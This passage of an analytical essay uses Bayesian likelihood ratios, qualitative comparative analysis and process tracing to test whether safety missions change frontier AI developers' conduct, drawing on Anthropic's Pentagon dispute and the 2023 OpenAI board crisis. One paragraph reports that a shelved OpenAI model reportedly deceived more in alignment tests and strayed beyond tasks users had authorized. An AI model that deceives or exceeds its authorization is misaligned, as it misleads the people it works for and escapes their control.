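The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Under the profit argument, a developer would not make this kind of costly decision. If a developer with an effective mission would refuse such a demand 60 percent of the time and an ordinary developer 15 percent, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of an effective mission.

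But companies without a safety mission sometimes refuse military work too. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested, and AI companies compete hard for the same kind of employee. If the chance of a refusal is 45 percent with an effective mission and 30 percent without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. When an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Since companies with and without a safety mission reversed their bans,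 Anthropic's reversal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, perhaps 0.8. For the refusal and the reversal together, a defensible range is about 1.2 to 4.

The other episode is a canceled release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

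Giving up a planned release in a fast-moving market hurts a company commercially. However, businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back. OpenAI's explanation adds little evidence, because a company with a safety brand would probably give a safety reason whatever its motive. Fairfield and Charman advise treating a statement as evidence that someone said it, not that it is true. The public is also less likely to hear about models that other companies quietly drop. A likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 2 seems reasonable.

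The next table continues the example of the person who started at 2 to 1 in favor and then saw one damaging episode with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. It adds the two new episodes at the low and high ends of their ranges, assuming that they are independent and that one hypothesis covers both firms.

| Evidence so far | Low ratios | High ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Starting verdict | 67% | 67% |
| After the damaging episode | 33% | 33% |
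| After Anthropic's refusal | 38% | 67% |
| After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 40% | 80% |

With the high ratios, this person would have believed in a mission effect at first, rejected it after the damaging episode, and believed in it more firmly than ever by the end of 2026. With the low ratios, the two new episodes barely matter. Both sets of ratios are defensible, so the episodes can't establish whether the mission has an effect, but they are a good reason to distrust a confident conclusion from 2024 that it has none.

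Adding only these two episodes would be cherry-picking. Anthropic also weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, and if that episode has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, the final figures fall to 25 and 67 percent. The analyst has to include every relevant episode up to the chosen date, even those that count against the hypothesis.

If she does, Bayes' rule needs no correction for her choice of date. But someone who keeps watching and announces a verdict at a convenient moment can still mislead people. In the example of kept promises, which starts with even odds, the odds will tend to fall as broken promises pile up if missions have no effect. Even so, there is a 44 percent chance that they will exceed 2 to 1 in favor at some point, and a 9 percent chance that they will exceed 9 to 1. A mild verdict such as 67 percent may therefore reflect little more than when someone chose to report it.

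### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured how often an ordinary AI company would refuse the Pentagon, so all these ratios are judgments. Political scientists have argued for years over whether such judgments belong in a formula.

Fairfield and Charman's tax study applies the method carefully. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield argued that it did so because the president had publicly challenged it to support the change after its candidate complained about inequality. Two rival explanations were that Chile's party system encourages consensus and that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer had much at stake.

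Officials told Fairfield that the government had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms, and had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman counted this as 30 decibels of evidence for her explanation over the one based on the party system, because the party system had not changed and, if it were the cause, should have produced consensus earlier. They counted it as only 3 decibels for her explanation over the one based on wealthy supporters, because those supporters' interests had changed over the years. Readers can see the reason for each figure, even if they dispute it.

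Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concludes that Bayesian process tracing in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for" in numerous respects. She questions several claims made for it, including that it prevents confirmation bias and that the order of the evidence doesn't matter.

Small biases in the same direction could compound across episodes. Someone who starts at 50 percent and gives each of three episodes a likelihood ratio of 2.25, only about 3.5 decibels, ends at 92 percent. A colleague who gives each of them 1.2 ends at just 63 percent. Neither ratio would seem unreasonable for any single episode, and the final percentage looks much more exact than the guesses behind it.

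Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers their method uses are partly arbitrary and that a workshop of a day or two is not enough to learn it. Their analysis of the Chilean reform ran longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They also warn that when the evidence points in different directions, small changes in the probabilities can have a large effect on the conclusion. The evidence about AI companies is mixed in this way, so a precise final probability that a safety mission changes their behavior would deserve little trust.

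*Understanding Bayesianism* responds to doubts about Bayesian analysis and takes a much more positive view of its use in case studies. The best argument for the method, which Bennett (2022) credits to Macartan Humphreys in *A Seminal Achievement*, is that researchers who draw causal conclusions from cases have to make judgments about likelihood anyway, and Bayesian analysis makes those judgments explicit. A commentator who says that the end of the superalignment team proved OpenAI's mission meaningless has implicitly assigned a very extreme likelihood ratio. If the commentator stated that ratio as, say, 1/100, others could ask whether it was reasonable.

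This defense is convincing if the aim is to find out where people disagree. Suppose a supporter and a skeptic both think a developer with an effective mission would have refused the Pentagon's demand 60 percent of the time. The supporter puts the chance for an ordinary developer at 15 percent, for a likelihood ratio of 4, and the skeptic puts it at 40 percent, for a ratio of 1.5. They disagree about how ordinary technology companies, not Anthropic, respond when a government customer demands terms they dislike, and they could study that using past disputes between such companies and the Pentagon.

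## Comparing cases by matching and by truth tables

To estimate the effect of a safety mission, we have to judge how a similar company without one would have behaved. Political scientists who study wars or revolutions also have few cases, and many look for a real case that closely matches the one they are studying. Others sort all the cases by their characteristics and check which combinations of characteristics go with the outcome.

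### The closest pairs

John Stuart Mill described the logic of comparing cases in *A System of Logic* in 1843. In his method of difference, the researcher compares two cases that differ in only one respect. If only one has the outcome, that difference is the cause or part of it. In his method of agreement, the researcher takes several cases that have the outcome and looks for the one thing they share.

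Companies differ in many ways, so researchers use a most-similar-cases design, choosing cases that match on as many background factors as possible but differ in the suspected cause. *Lijphart comparative politics and the comparative method*, a set of notes on articles by the political scientist Arend Lijphart, reports that he argued in 1975 that researchers with many variables and few cases can either find more cases and use statistics, or reduce the number of variables by picking a few highly comparable cases. People who study frontier developers can only do the second.

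Anthropic and OpenAI are probably the closest match in the industry. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies are American and sell closed models at the frontier. Both also have a safety mission, so comparing them can't show the effect of having one, only how much two firms with missions can differ. Anthropic leads by 0.38 points on the July 2026 index, and the widest gap is in governance, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI a C. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's lead could reflect a stronger mission, but it could also reflect differences in age, legal structure and leadership.

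OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in mission only if the DeepMind founders' worries about AI don't count as one. Their scores are 0.27 points apart, which is less than the gap between the two companies that both have missions. Other differences between firms can evidently affect scores as much as any mission effect inferred from this pair. The two have the same letter grade in three domains, and OpenAI is one step higher in safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. Ownership could explain OpenAI's lead in governance, because Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet and the institute finds it unclear which body inside it could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

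Matching on origins would pair Anthropic with xAI. People from OpenAI's early years founded both companies, two years apart, and neither began inside a larger company. The gap between them is 2.01 points, more than seven times the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But xAI's mission is disputed too, and its models were well behind the leaders' for part of 2026. Each of these matches is defensible, but a single pair cannot separate the effect of the mission from the effects of everything else that differs.

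The method of agreement works a little better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only firms that scored 2.0 or more. If Google DeepMind has no safety mission, a firm can reach 2.0 without one. But all three are American-owned, have closed models, work at the frontier, belong to the Frontier Model Forum and completed the survey, so the method can't isolate one of these as the cause.

### Coding the nine firms

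The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 to make this kind of comparison systematic. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) explains the steps. The researcher chooses an outcome, a set of cases that could have had it, and then the conditions, which are characteristics that might explain the outcome. Each case either has or lacks each condition, so a truth table with one row for every possible combination of k conditions has 2ᵏ rows.

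For the AI companies, the outcome is a score of at least 2.0 (a C) on the July index. The four conditions are a safety mission, an American owner, closed weights for the flagship model (outsiders can't download it) and a place at the capability frontier. The table gives the codings as of late 2026.

| Developer | Safety mission | American owner | Closed flagship | At the frontier | Scored 2.0 or more |
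|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Depends on date | No |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Uncertain | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Uncertain | No | No |

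The frontier codings rely on an index of model capability. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). A cutoff of 50 puts three firms at the frontier, but that cutoff is arbitrary.

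xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is harder to place. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported in August that its new model was level with OpenAI's best and behind only Anthropic's. Grok 4.3, released earlier, had scored 23 points lower, and by late October no Grok model ranked above Gemini 4 Argon. The company was therefore at the frontier in August, but probably not in early June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, or in late October.

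The coding for weights can also change. Meta became known for releasing the weights of its Llama models, but Artificial Analysis lists only Meta's own API and coding tool as ways to use Muse Ember. DeepSeek and Z.ai still release weights. Alibaba and Mistral have released some strong models and kept others closed, so their coding is uncertain. This hardly matters, because both scored far below 2.0.

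The truth table below assumes that only Anthropic and OpenAI have safety missions, that xAI is not at the frontier, and that Alibaba and Mistral have open flagship models.

| Safety mission | American owner | Closed flagship | At the frontier | Firms | Share that scored 2.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2/2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Google DeepMind | 1/1 |
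| No | Yes | Yes | No | Meta, xAI | 0/2 |
| No | No | No | No | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | 0/4 |

Only four of the 16 rows contain a firm, or five if Alibaba or Mistral has a closed flagship. Other defensible codings of xAI and Google DeepMind fill between three and six rows. QCA researchers call the empty rows remainders. Under every coding, each firm with a safety mission is also American and closed, so the table provides no evidence about developers with a safety mission that are Chinese or that release their weights.

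The example table has no contradictions, meaning rows in which some cases have the outcome and others don't. Contradictions are common in larger studies. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing* reproduces a table on the survival of European democracies between the world wars, in which Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany share a row. All four were rich, urban, literate and industrial, but Germany's democracy collapsed. A researcher who finds a contradiction has to recheck the cases for a missing condition or a coding mistake.

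### Two codings that decide the result

QCA asks whether a condition is sufficient for the outcome, necessary for it, both or neither. For yes-or-no codings, two fractions measure this:

consistency = firms with both the condition and the outcome / firms with the condition

coverage = firms with both the condition and the outcome / firms with the outcome

Perfect consistency means every firm with the condition had the outcome. Perfect coverage means no firm had the outcome without the condition, so the coverage fraction also measures consistency in a test for necessity. Rubinson and Ragin require consistency of at least 0.8 to call a combination sufficient when the cases are organizations or countries, and more than 0.9 to call a condition almost always necessary.

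Their example uses interviews with 39 women whom American authorities had sent back to Mexico. Those who had little education, no job, strong ties to the United States and long experience of crossing the border nearly all planned to cross again (a consistency of 0.99). But coverage was only 0.27, because most of the women who planned to cross didn't fit that description.

For the safety mission, the result depends on how the researcher classifies Google DeepMind and xAI.

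| Firms with a safety mission | Consistency | Coverage | The mission is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 2/2 | 2/3 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3/3 | 3/3 | Sufficient and necessary |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 2/3 | 2/3 | Neither |
| All four | 3/4 | 3/3 | Necessary, not sufficient |

With nine firms and two disputed codings, all four logically possible answers appear.

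The cutoff for the outcome matters just as much, because Google DeepMind's score was 2.01. If four reviewers graded it in a domain and one had given it a C- instead of a C, its overall score would have dropped by 0.3/(4 × 6), or 0.0125 points, about enough to take it below 2.0. Only Anthropic and OpenAI would then have the outcome. Counting just those two as safety-branded would make the mission both sufficient and necessary, and adding Google DeepMind would reduce consistency to 2/3. One reason to keep the 2.0 cutoff is that it falls in the widest gap between neighboring scores, from Google DeepMind down to Meta at 1.32, and any cutoff in that gap gives the same results.

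Researchers can avoid a yes or no by using fuzzy sets, in which a case can belong to a category partially. Suppose Google DeepMind's membership in the category of developers with a safety mission is 0.6 and xAI's is 0.4. Consistency (2.6/3.0) and coverage (2.6/3) are then both 0.87, so the mission passes the test for sufficiency and narrowly fails the one for necessity. It would pass both if Google DeepMind's membership were above 0.7. Partial membership represents unclear cases more faithfully than a yes or no, but people who disagree about DeepMind's founding will also disagree about whether it deserves 0.6 or 0.8.

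### Which conditions drop out

QCA software next simplifies the table. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition is irrelevant in that setting and the software drops it. In the truth table above, the row with Anthropic and OpenAI differs from Google DeepMind's only in the mission. The software therefore drops the mission and concludes that American firms with closed models at the frontier score 2.0 or more.

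The software can simplify further by assuming that each empty row would have had whichever outcome makes the answer shortest. Rubinson and Ragin call the result the parsimonious solution. They think it is often too simple but recommend reporting it with at least one other solution. Here are the parsimonious solutions for each coding of the mission, depending on whether xAI counts as being at the frontier.

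| Firms with a safety mission | xAI not at the frontier | xAI at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Frontier | Mission |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Mission or frontier, equally good | Mission |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Frontier | Frontier without a mission |
| All four | Frontier | No solution |

If only Anthropic and OpenAI have missions, the explanation is either market leadership or safety mission, depending on whether the researcher looks up xAI's ranking in June or in August. The oddest result, that firms score well because they lack a mission, arises when Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI share a row with contradictory outcomes. One of the three scored badly, so the row's consistency is 2/3, which is too low for it to count as a success. Google DeepMind is then the only success.

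Rubinson and Ragin would not accept such a result from the software. They want researchers to investigate a contradiction and perhaps add a condition. Adding "has a serious safety team" would separate xAI from the others, but a researcher who adds it after seeing xAI's F has the same problem as one who chooses labels for a significance test after seeing the scores.

### Lieberson's objections

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson criticized the use of Mill's methods with few cases in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991). Researchers who use them have to assume that causes are deterministic rather than probabilistic, that there are no measurement errors, that there is only one cause, and that causes don't interact. He thought these assumptions were normally unrealistic.

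All four assumptions are doubtful for AI companies. A mission may make careful conduct more likely without guaranteeing it, and Google DeepMind's score of 2.01 shows how much a small grading error can matter. Customers and regulators also influence conduct. A mission may matter only in a firm rich enough to pay for safety research. If so, comparing two struggling firms would wrongly suggest that a mission has no effect.

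Jukka Savolainen defended Mill's methods in a 1994 reply in *Social Forces*. The methods are easiest to defend as a way to rule out claims. One clear exception refutes the claim that every company with a safety mission scores well, even if other causes also affect scores. Finding the true cause by elimination is much harder, because the researcher must already have included it among the candidates.

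QCA was designed partly to allow for interactions and for several routes to the same outcome, so Lieberson's last two objections apply to it less. His first objection, about chance, remains disputed. According to Cooper and Glaesser, Lieberson and the sociologist John Goldthorpe both argue that QCA is poorly suited to processes that involve chance, although Ragin has used the language of probability since his first book on the method.

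Consistency thresholds below 1 are meant to allow for some exceptions, but they can't with so few firms. A group needs at least five members to reach 0.8 with one exception. At most four of the nine firms have a safety mission, so a single failure always puts the mission below the threshold. In practice, QCA therefore treats the mission as something that must work every time, as Lieberson said.

In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon recommends comparing probabilities instead. His example is Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign threats help cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes pointed to countries that were threatened but had no revolution. These cases refute the theory if it means that threats always lead to revolution, but Sekhon shows that the same data support it if it means only that threats make revolution more likely.

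The result is similar for the nine firms. If xAI is coded as having a safety mission and Google DeepMind as not having one, the mission is neither necessary nor sufficient in QCA. Yet two of the three firms with a mission scored 2.0 or more, compared with one of the six without. The difference is larger in the other three codings. These comparisons don't remove confounders, but a QCA result of "neither necessary nor sufficient" doesn't show that a mission has no effect.

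### Tests with known answers

With real data, nobody can be sure that QCA has found the true causes. Lucas and Szatrowski (2014), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, therefore ran QCA on several artificial data sets they had created with known causes. Only 3 of the 70 solutions gave the correct causal account. Lucas and Szatrowski concluded that researchers should reject QCA in favor of existing qualitative methods.

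Defenders replied that this was not a fair test. Olsen (2014), in *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions*, reproduced some of the results with standard QCA software, so she disputes their meaning, not the arithmetic. She objects that the data contained random error instead of a mixture of necessary and sufficient causes, and that nobody can have background knowledge about invented cases. Rohlfing (2015), in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, reports that Ragin also objected to the lack of case knowledge in simulations.

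Rohlfing, who is not an opponent of QCA, finds the argument about case knowledge self-defeating. Software simplifies a truth table to find which conditions are irrelevant. If researchers could tell that from their knowledge of the cases, they would not need the truth table. But he also faults Lucas and Szatrowski for relying on single simulations, which can't show how well a method performs in general. Elsewhere, he mentions a "notorious mistake" in the first of these simulations.

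The figure of 3 in 70 is therefore a poor estimate of how often QCA fails. Other simulations still give reason to doubt its results with only nine cases. *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* reports that the method often needs large data sets to recover even a fairly simple causal model, but that larger data sets are harder to keep free of the errors that mislead it. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, shows that ignoring measurement error in exploratory work can lead to badly wrong conclusions. *Surprised, anyone?* (2015), a blog post by Rohlfing, replies that measurement error threatens every empirical method. That is true, but a study of nine firms can tolerate very little of it.

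Case knowledge does not make the analysis of AI companies reliable either. Their histories are unusually well documented, but informed people still disagree about whether xAI or Google DeepMind began with a safety mission.

### How many conditions nine firms can bear

With enough conditions, every case has its own row. Contradictions are then impossible, and the table will fit any set of outcomes perfectly, even one generated by coin tosses. As a rule of thumb, Rihoux (2016), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) and Set-Theoretic / Configurational Comparative Methods*, suggests that a study have at least three times as many cases as conditions, and preferably as many cases as the truth table has rows. Four conditions would therefore need at least 12 cases, and preferably 16. Nine firms are enough for three conditions under either version of the rule.

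The parsimonious solution depends on which of the four conditions is dropped, so dropping one doesn't settle much. If only Anthropic and OpenAI have missions and xAI is off the frontier, dropping either closed weights or American ownership leaves the frontier as the solution. Dropping the frontier condition puts Google DeepMind in the same row as Meta and xAI, and the solution becomes the safety mission.

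The best-known benchmarks come from Marx and Dusa's *Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification* (2011). They tested whether badly specified models produce contradictions and low consistency. Their tables limit the number of conditions for a given number of cases, so that researchers don't mistake random data for a pattern. Mkrtchyan and Thiem reject these limits in *A Phantom Menace*. They argue that chance can duplicate any data set that a real causal structure produces, so researchers can't use a ratio of conditions to cases to tell the two apart, and that the benchmarks force researchers into false conclusions.

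A small calculation suggests that the original four-condition table would not fit just any set of scores. Of the 84 ways to choose which three of the nine firms score 2.0 or more, between two and five would leave the table free of contradictions, depending on whether Alibaba and Mistral have closed flagships. The real scores therefore fit much better than most random ones would. But the frontier condition separates Google DeepMind from Meta and xAI, so the good fit is not evidence that a safety mission changes behavior.

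Adding firms would be better than removing conditions, as the subtitle of *Case-to-condition ratios in qualitative comparative analysis* (Glaesser, 2025) suggests. Grading Amazon, Microsoft and Moonshot AI by the institute's criteria would bring the total to 12 firms. But none of them began with a safety mission, so they could fill only the truth-table rows for firms without one. The comparison most needs a safety-mission developer that is behind the frontier, is based outside the United States or releases its weights openly.

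### Claims the truth table can refute

Rubinson and Ragin say that QCA is the wrong technique for finding the separate effect of one factor, which is what a study of the mission effect tries to find. QCA describes which combinations of factors occur with an outcome, and in their view researchers can draw causal conclusions only by studying the individual cases.

The method can still refute absolute claims without a p-value or a prior, provided that the person making them accepts the coding. Google DeepMind's grade refutes the claim that only a safety-branded developer can earn a C, if Google DeepMind isn't counted as one. If xAI's founding purpose counts as a safety mission, its grade refutes the claim that a founding safety mission guarantees a C.

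But few people who defend Anthropic or OpenAI would make such absolute claims. Most believe the mission makes the company somewhat more careful than it would otherwise be. That could be true even if ordinary firms sometimes score well and firms with missions sometimes score badly. Testing it requires evidence about how people inside one company made a particular decision.

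## Tracing causes inside the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

The best-documented decision of this kind is the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company has since made public a long memo the directors received before voting, private text messages from the following days, and sworn testimony from three of the four directors who voted.

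Political scientists study such material by process tracing, in which they test causal explanations of a single case against detailed evidence of how events unfolded. They break each explanation into steps, work out what evidence each step would have left in documents and memories, and look for it.

### Four tests

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts evidence into four tests, based on whether the explanation would be seriously weakened without the evidence and whether the evidence would be surprising if the explanation were wrong. The table applies these tests to a school's suspicion that a teacher leaked an exam.

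| Test | Evidence | If the school finds it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The teacher had complained about money | Slightly more suspicion | Slightly less suspicion |
| Hoop | The teacher had access to the exam before the leak | Still a suspect, like everyone else with access | Cleared |
| Smoking gun | A student has a photo of the exam, sent from the teacher's phone | Almost certainly guilty | Slightly less suspicion, since most people would be more careful |
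| Doubly decisive | Every teacher's copy had a different misprint, and the leaked copy has this teacher's | Guilty, and the others are cleared | Cleared |

The four names stand for rough ranges of the likelihood ratio, and most real evidence falls between them. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and none has turned up about OpenAI's board.

### Three readings of the crisis

One interpretation of the crisis is that the mission had real power over OpenAI, because a board bound to it removed Sam Altman, a very successful chief executive. Another is that the mission influenced the directors, but staff and investors forced them to reverse the decision within five days. A third is that the directors had fallen out with Altman over his honesty and how he ran the company, and safety was incidental.

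The force and defeat readings give the same motive for the directors' decision to fire Altman, and only the management reading gives a different one. Readers therefore can't use evidence about the motive to determine whether the mission lost, or infer the motive from Altman's return.

Evidence that the mission influenced OpenAI's board has to be something that a board without a special mission would probably not have said or done. Removing a successful chief executive does not meet that standard alone. Hewlett-Packard had no special mission and was doing well in 2010, when its board forced out Mark Hurd after an inquiry found inaccurate expense reports.

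### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The same day, Robison (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that the company had given no details. OpenAI did restate its mission in the announcement and mention that its independent directors held no equity.

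The management reading predicts a complaint about candor, but this one is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because boards rarely explain a firing in detail, partly for legal reasons. In a second statement on Sunday, the directors called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes their explanation that Altman's lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company as they were supposed to. The second statement is weak evidence for the mission reading, since a nonprofit board would probably mention its mission whatever had upset it.

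By Monday the board had hired Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that it had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety" (Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023)). Some readers argued that Shear would have left out the word "specific" if safety had played no part. But Shear also said the board's reasoning was "completely different" and that he had its support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

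Shear's statement works best as a hoop test. If the directors had acted to stop one dangerous product or experiment, Shear, their appointee, should have heard about it, so that version of the force reading fails the test. The statement doesn't rule out a more general worry about trusting Altman with powerful AI, so it was moderate evidence for the management reading.

On the same Monday, 738 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. They complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations. According to the letter, which *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces, the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

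Hewlett-Packard's directors would very probably not have said that about their own company. The remark was the first evidence from the crisis that came close to a smoking gun for the mission's influence. In 2023, however, only the board's opponents had reported it, and it concerned what the directors would accept after the vote, not why they had voted.

Altman returned within five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, left the board. His return was strong evidence for the defeat reading over the force reading, since the directors could not make their decision last a week. It was little help in distinguishing the defeat reading from the management reading, because employees who liked working for Altman would have wanted him back whatever the directors' reasons had been.

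### The lawyers' summary and Toner's account

In March 2024, Isaac (2024) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the firing. The next day, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents.

WilmerHale found that the firing came from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The lawyers accepted the board's original announcement as an accurate account of its reasons. They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or any warning to key stakeholders, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

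WilmerHale's finding was the strongest evidence for the management reading up to that point. Defenders of the force reading could reply that "product safety" is narrower than the long-term dangers in OpenAI's charter. But WilmerHale also ruled out concern about the pace of development as a reason for the board's decision, and a board that wanted to slow the race to more powerful AI would surely have had that concern.

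There are reasons to be somewhat skeptical of the summary, though. The two board members who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers (OpenAI), had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in announcing that its products had not caused alarm. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check whether the summary left anything out.

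In a podcast interview two months later, Toner said Altman had for years withheld information from the board or misrepresented what was happening at the company. According to Field, the alleged lies and omissions mainly concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of the company's startup fund, and the release of products such as ChatGPT.

Only one of these is plainly about safety, but it connects the management reading with the other two. A director who relies on the chief executive to report which safety checks the company has done can't protect the mission if the reports are false. Toner's account was therefore modest evidence that the mission had some influence. It would have been stronger evidence if she had given it before the firing, when she wasn't yet defending a decision that led to her losing her board seat.

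### The 52-page memo

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was the only company executive among the four directors who voted to remove Altman. Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025, and the transcript became public that autumn. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) at their request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

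The memo is better evidence than any interview because Sutskever wrote it before the vote, when he could not have known how the affair would end. It strongly supports the claim that the directors were concerned about Altman's honesty when they fired him.

Sutskever's memo is weaker evidence that Altman was dishonest than of why the board voted to remove him. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check several of her claims with the people they concerned. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But explaining the vote requires only that the directors believed the charges.

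Sutskever also confirmed under oath Toner's remark about destroying the company. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, perhaps more bluntly, that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed with her at the time, so he had no reason to invent a defense of her position. Her remark is strong evidence that at least one director ranked the mission above the company's survival.

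The transcript also revealed merger talks with Anthropic after the firing. The Information reported that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the deal, which could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. Few commercial boards would consider handing their company to a competitor whose founders had left it partly over how to handle the technology's risks. OpenAI's charter, however, already promised to help a safety-conscious rival under certain conditions. But the board also urgently needed a leader, and Amodei knew the company well. The talks are modest evidence that the mission influenced what the directors did after firing Altman, and weaker evidence about why they fired him.

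Other parts of the deposition suggested a more ordinary boardroom fight. In October 2023, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed her possibly leaving the board, and at one point Sutskever supported it. Toner may therefore have had a personal reason to want Altman gone. This fits the management reading a little better than the other two, but it can't explain why Sutskever wanted Altman fired.

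### Testimony at the trial

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. His lawyers had a strong incentive to present the firing as a fight over that mission, but much of the testimony supported the management reading.

Toner said there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also testified that the directors had not mainly been worried about ChatGPT's safety (Slashdot, *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*). Toner would have looked better if she had claimed to be protecting the public from a dangerous product, so her denial is more convincing than the same denial from OpenAI's committee.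 Altman disputed that he was dishonest.

Murati's testimony was the clearest support for the management reading. She said her concern was not safety but "Sam creating chaos" (Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). A list of complaints she wrote in September 2022, more than a year before the firing, likewise describes constant panic, changing priorities and pressure to reach $100 million in revenue. Murati was not a director, though, and the directors may have acted on what she told them for different reasons.

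McCauley explained why dishonesty might have mattered more at OpenAI than elsewhere. She had understood the nonprofit to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", but resisting that pressure required its leaders to keep the board informed (Piedmont Exedra). She also doubted that the board was really overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

Directors of an ordinary company also depend on what the chief executive tells them, but they can check the sales figures and the share price. OpenAI's directors had no comparable figure for how carefully the company was testing its models. If McCauley's account is right, the directors' worry about honesty was partly a worry about safety, and safety was not incidental, contrary to the management reading. A skeptic can reply that directors of any nonprofit would describe a quarrel with their chief executive in terms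 of the nonprofit's purpose, particularly when they testify years later.

Two documents from 2023 are partial evidence against the skeptic's view. The jury heard that Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that the directors relied partly on the memo when they voted. Sutskever therefore raised safety before the vote, though one phrase in 52 pages doesn't prove that it was the main issue.

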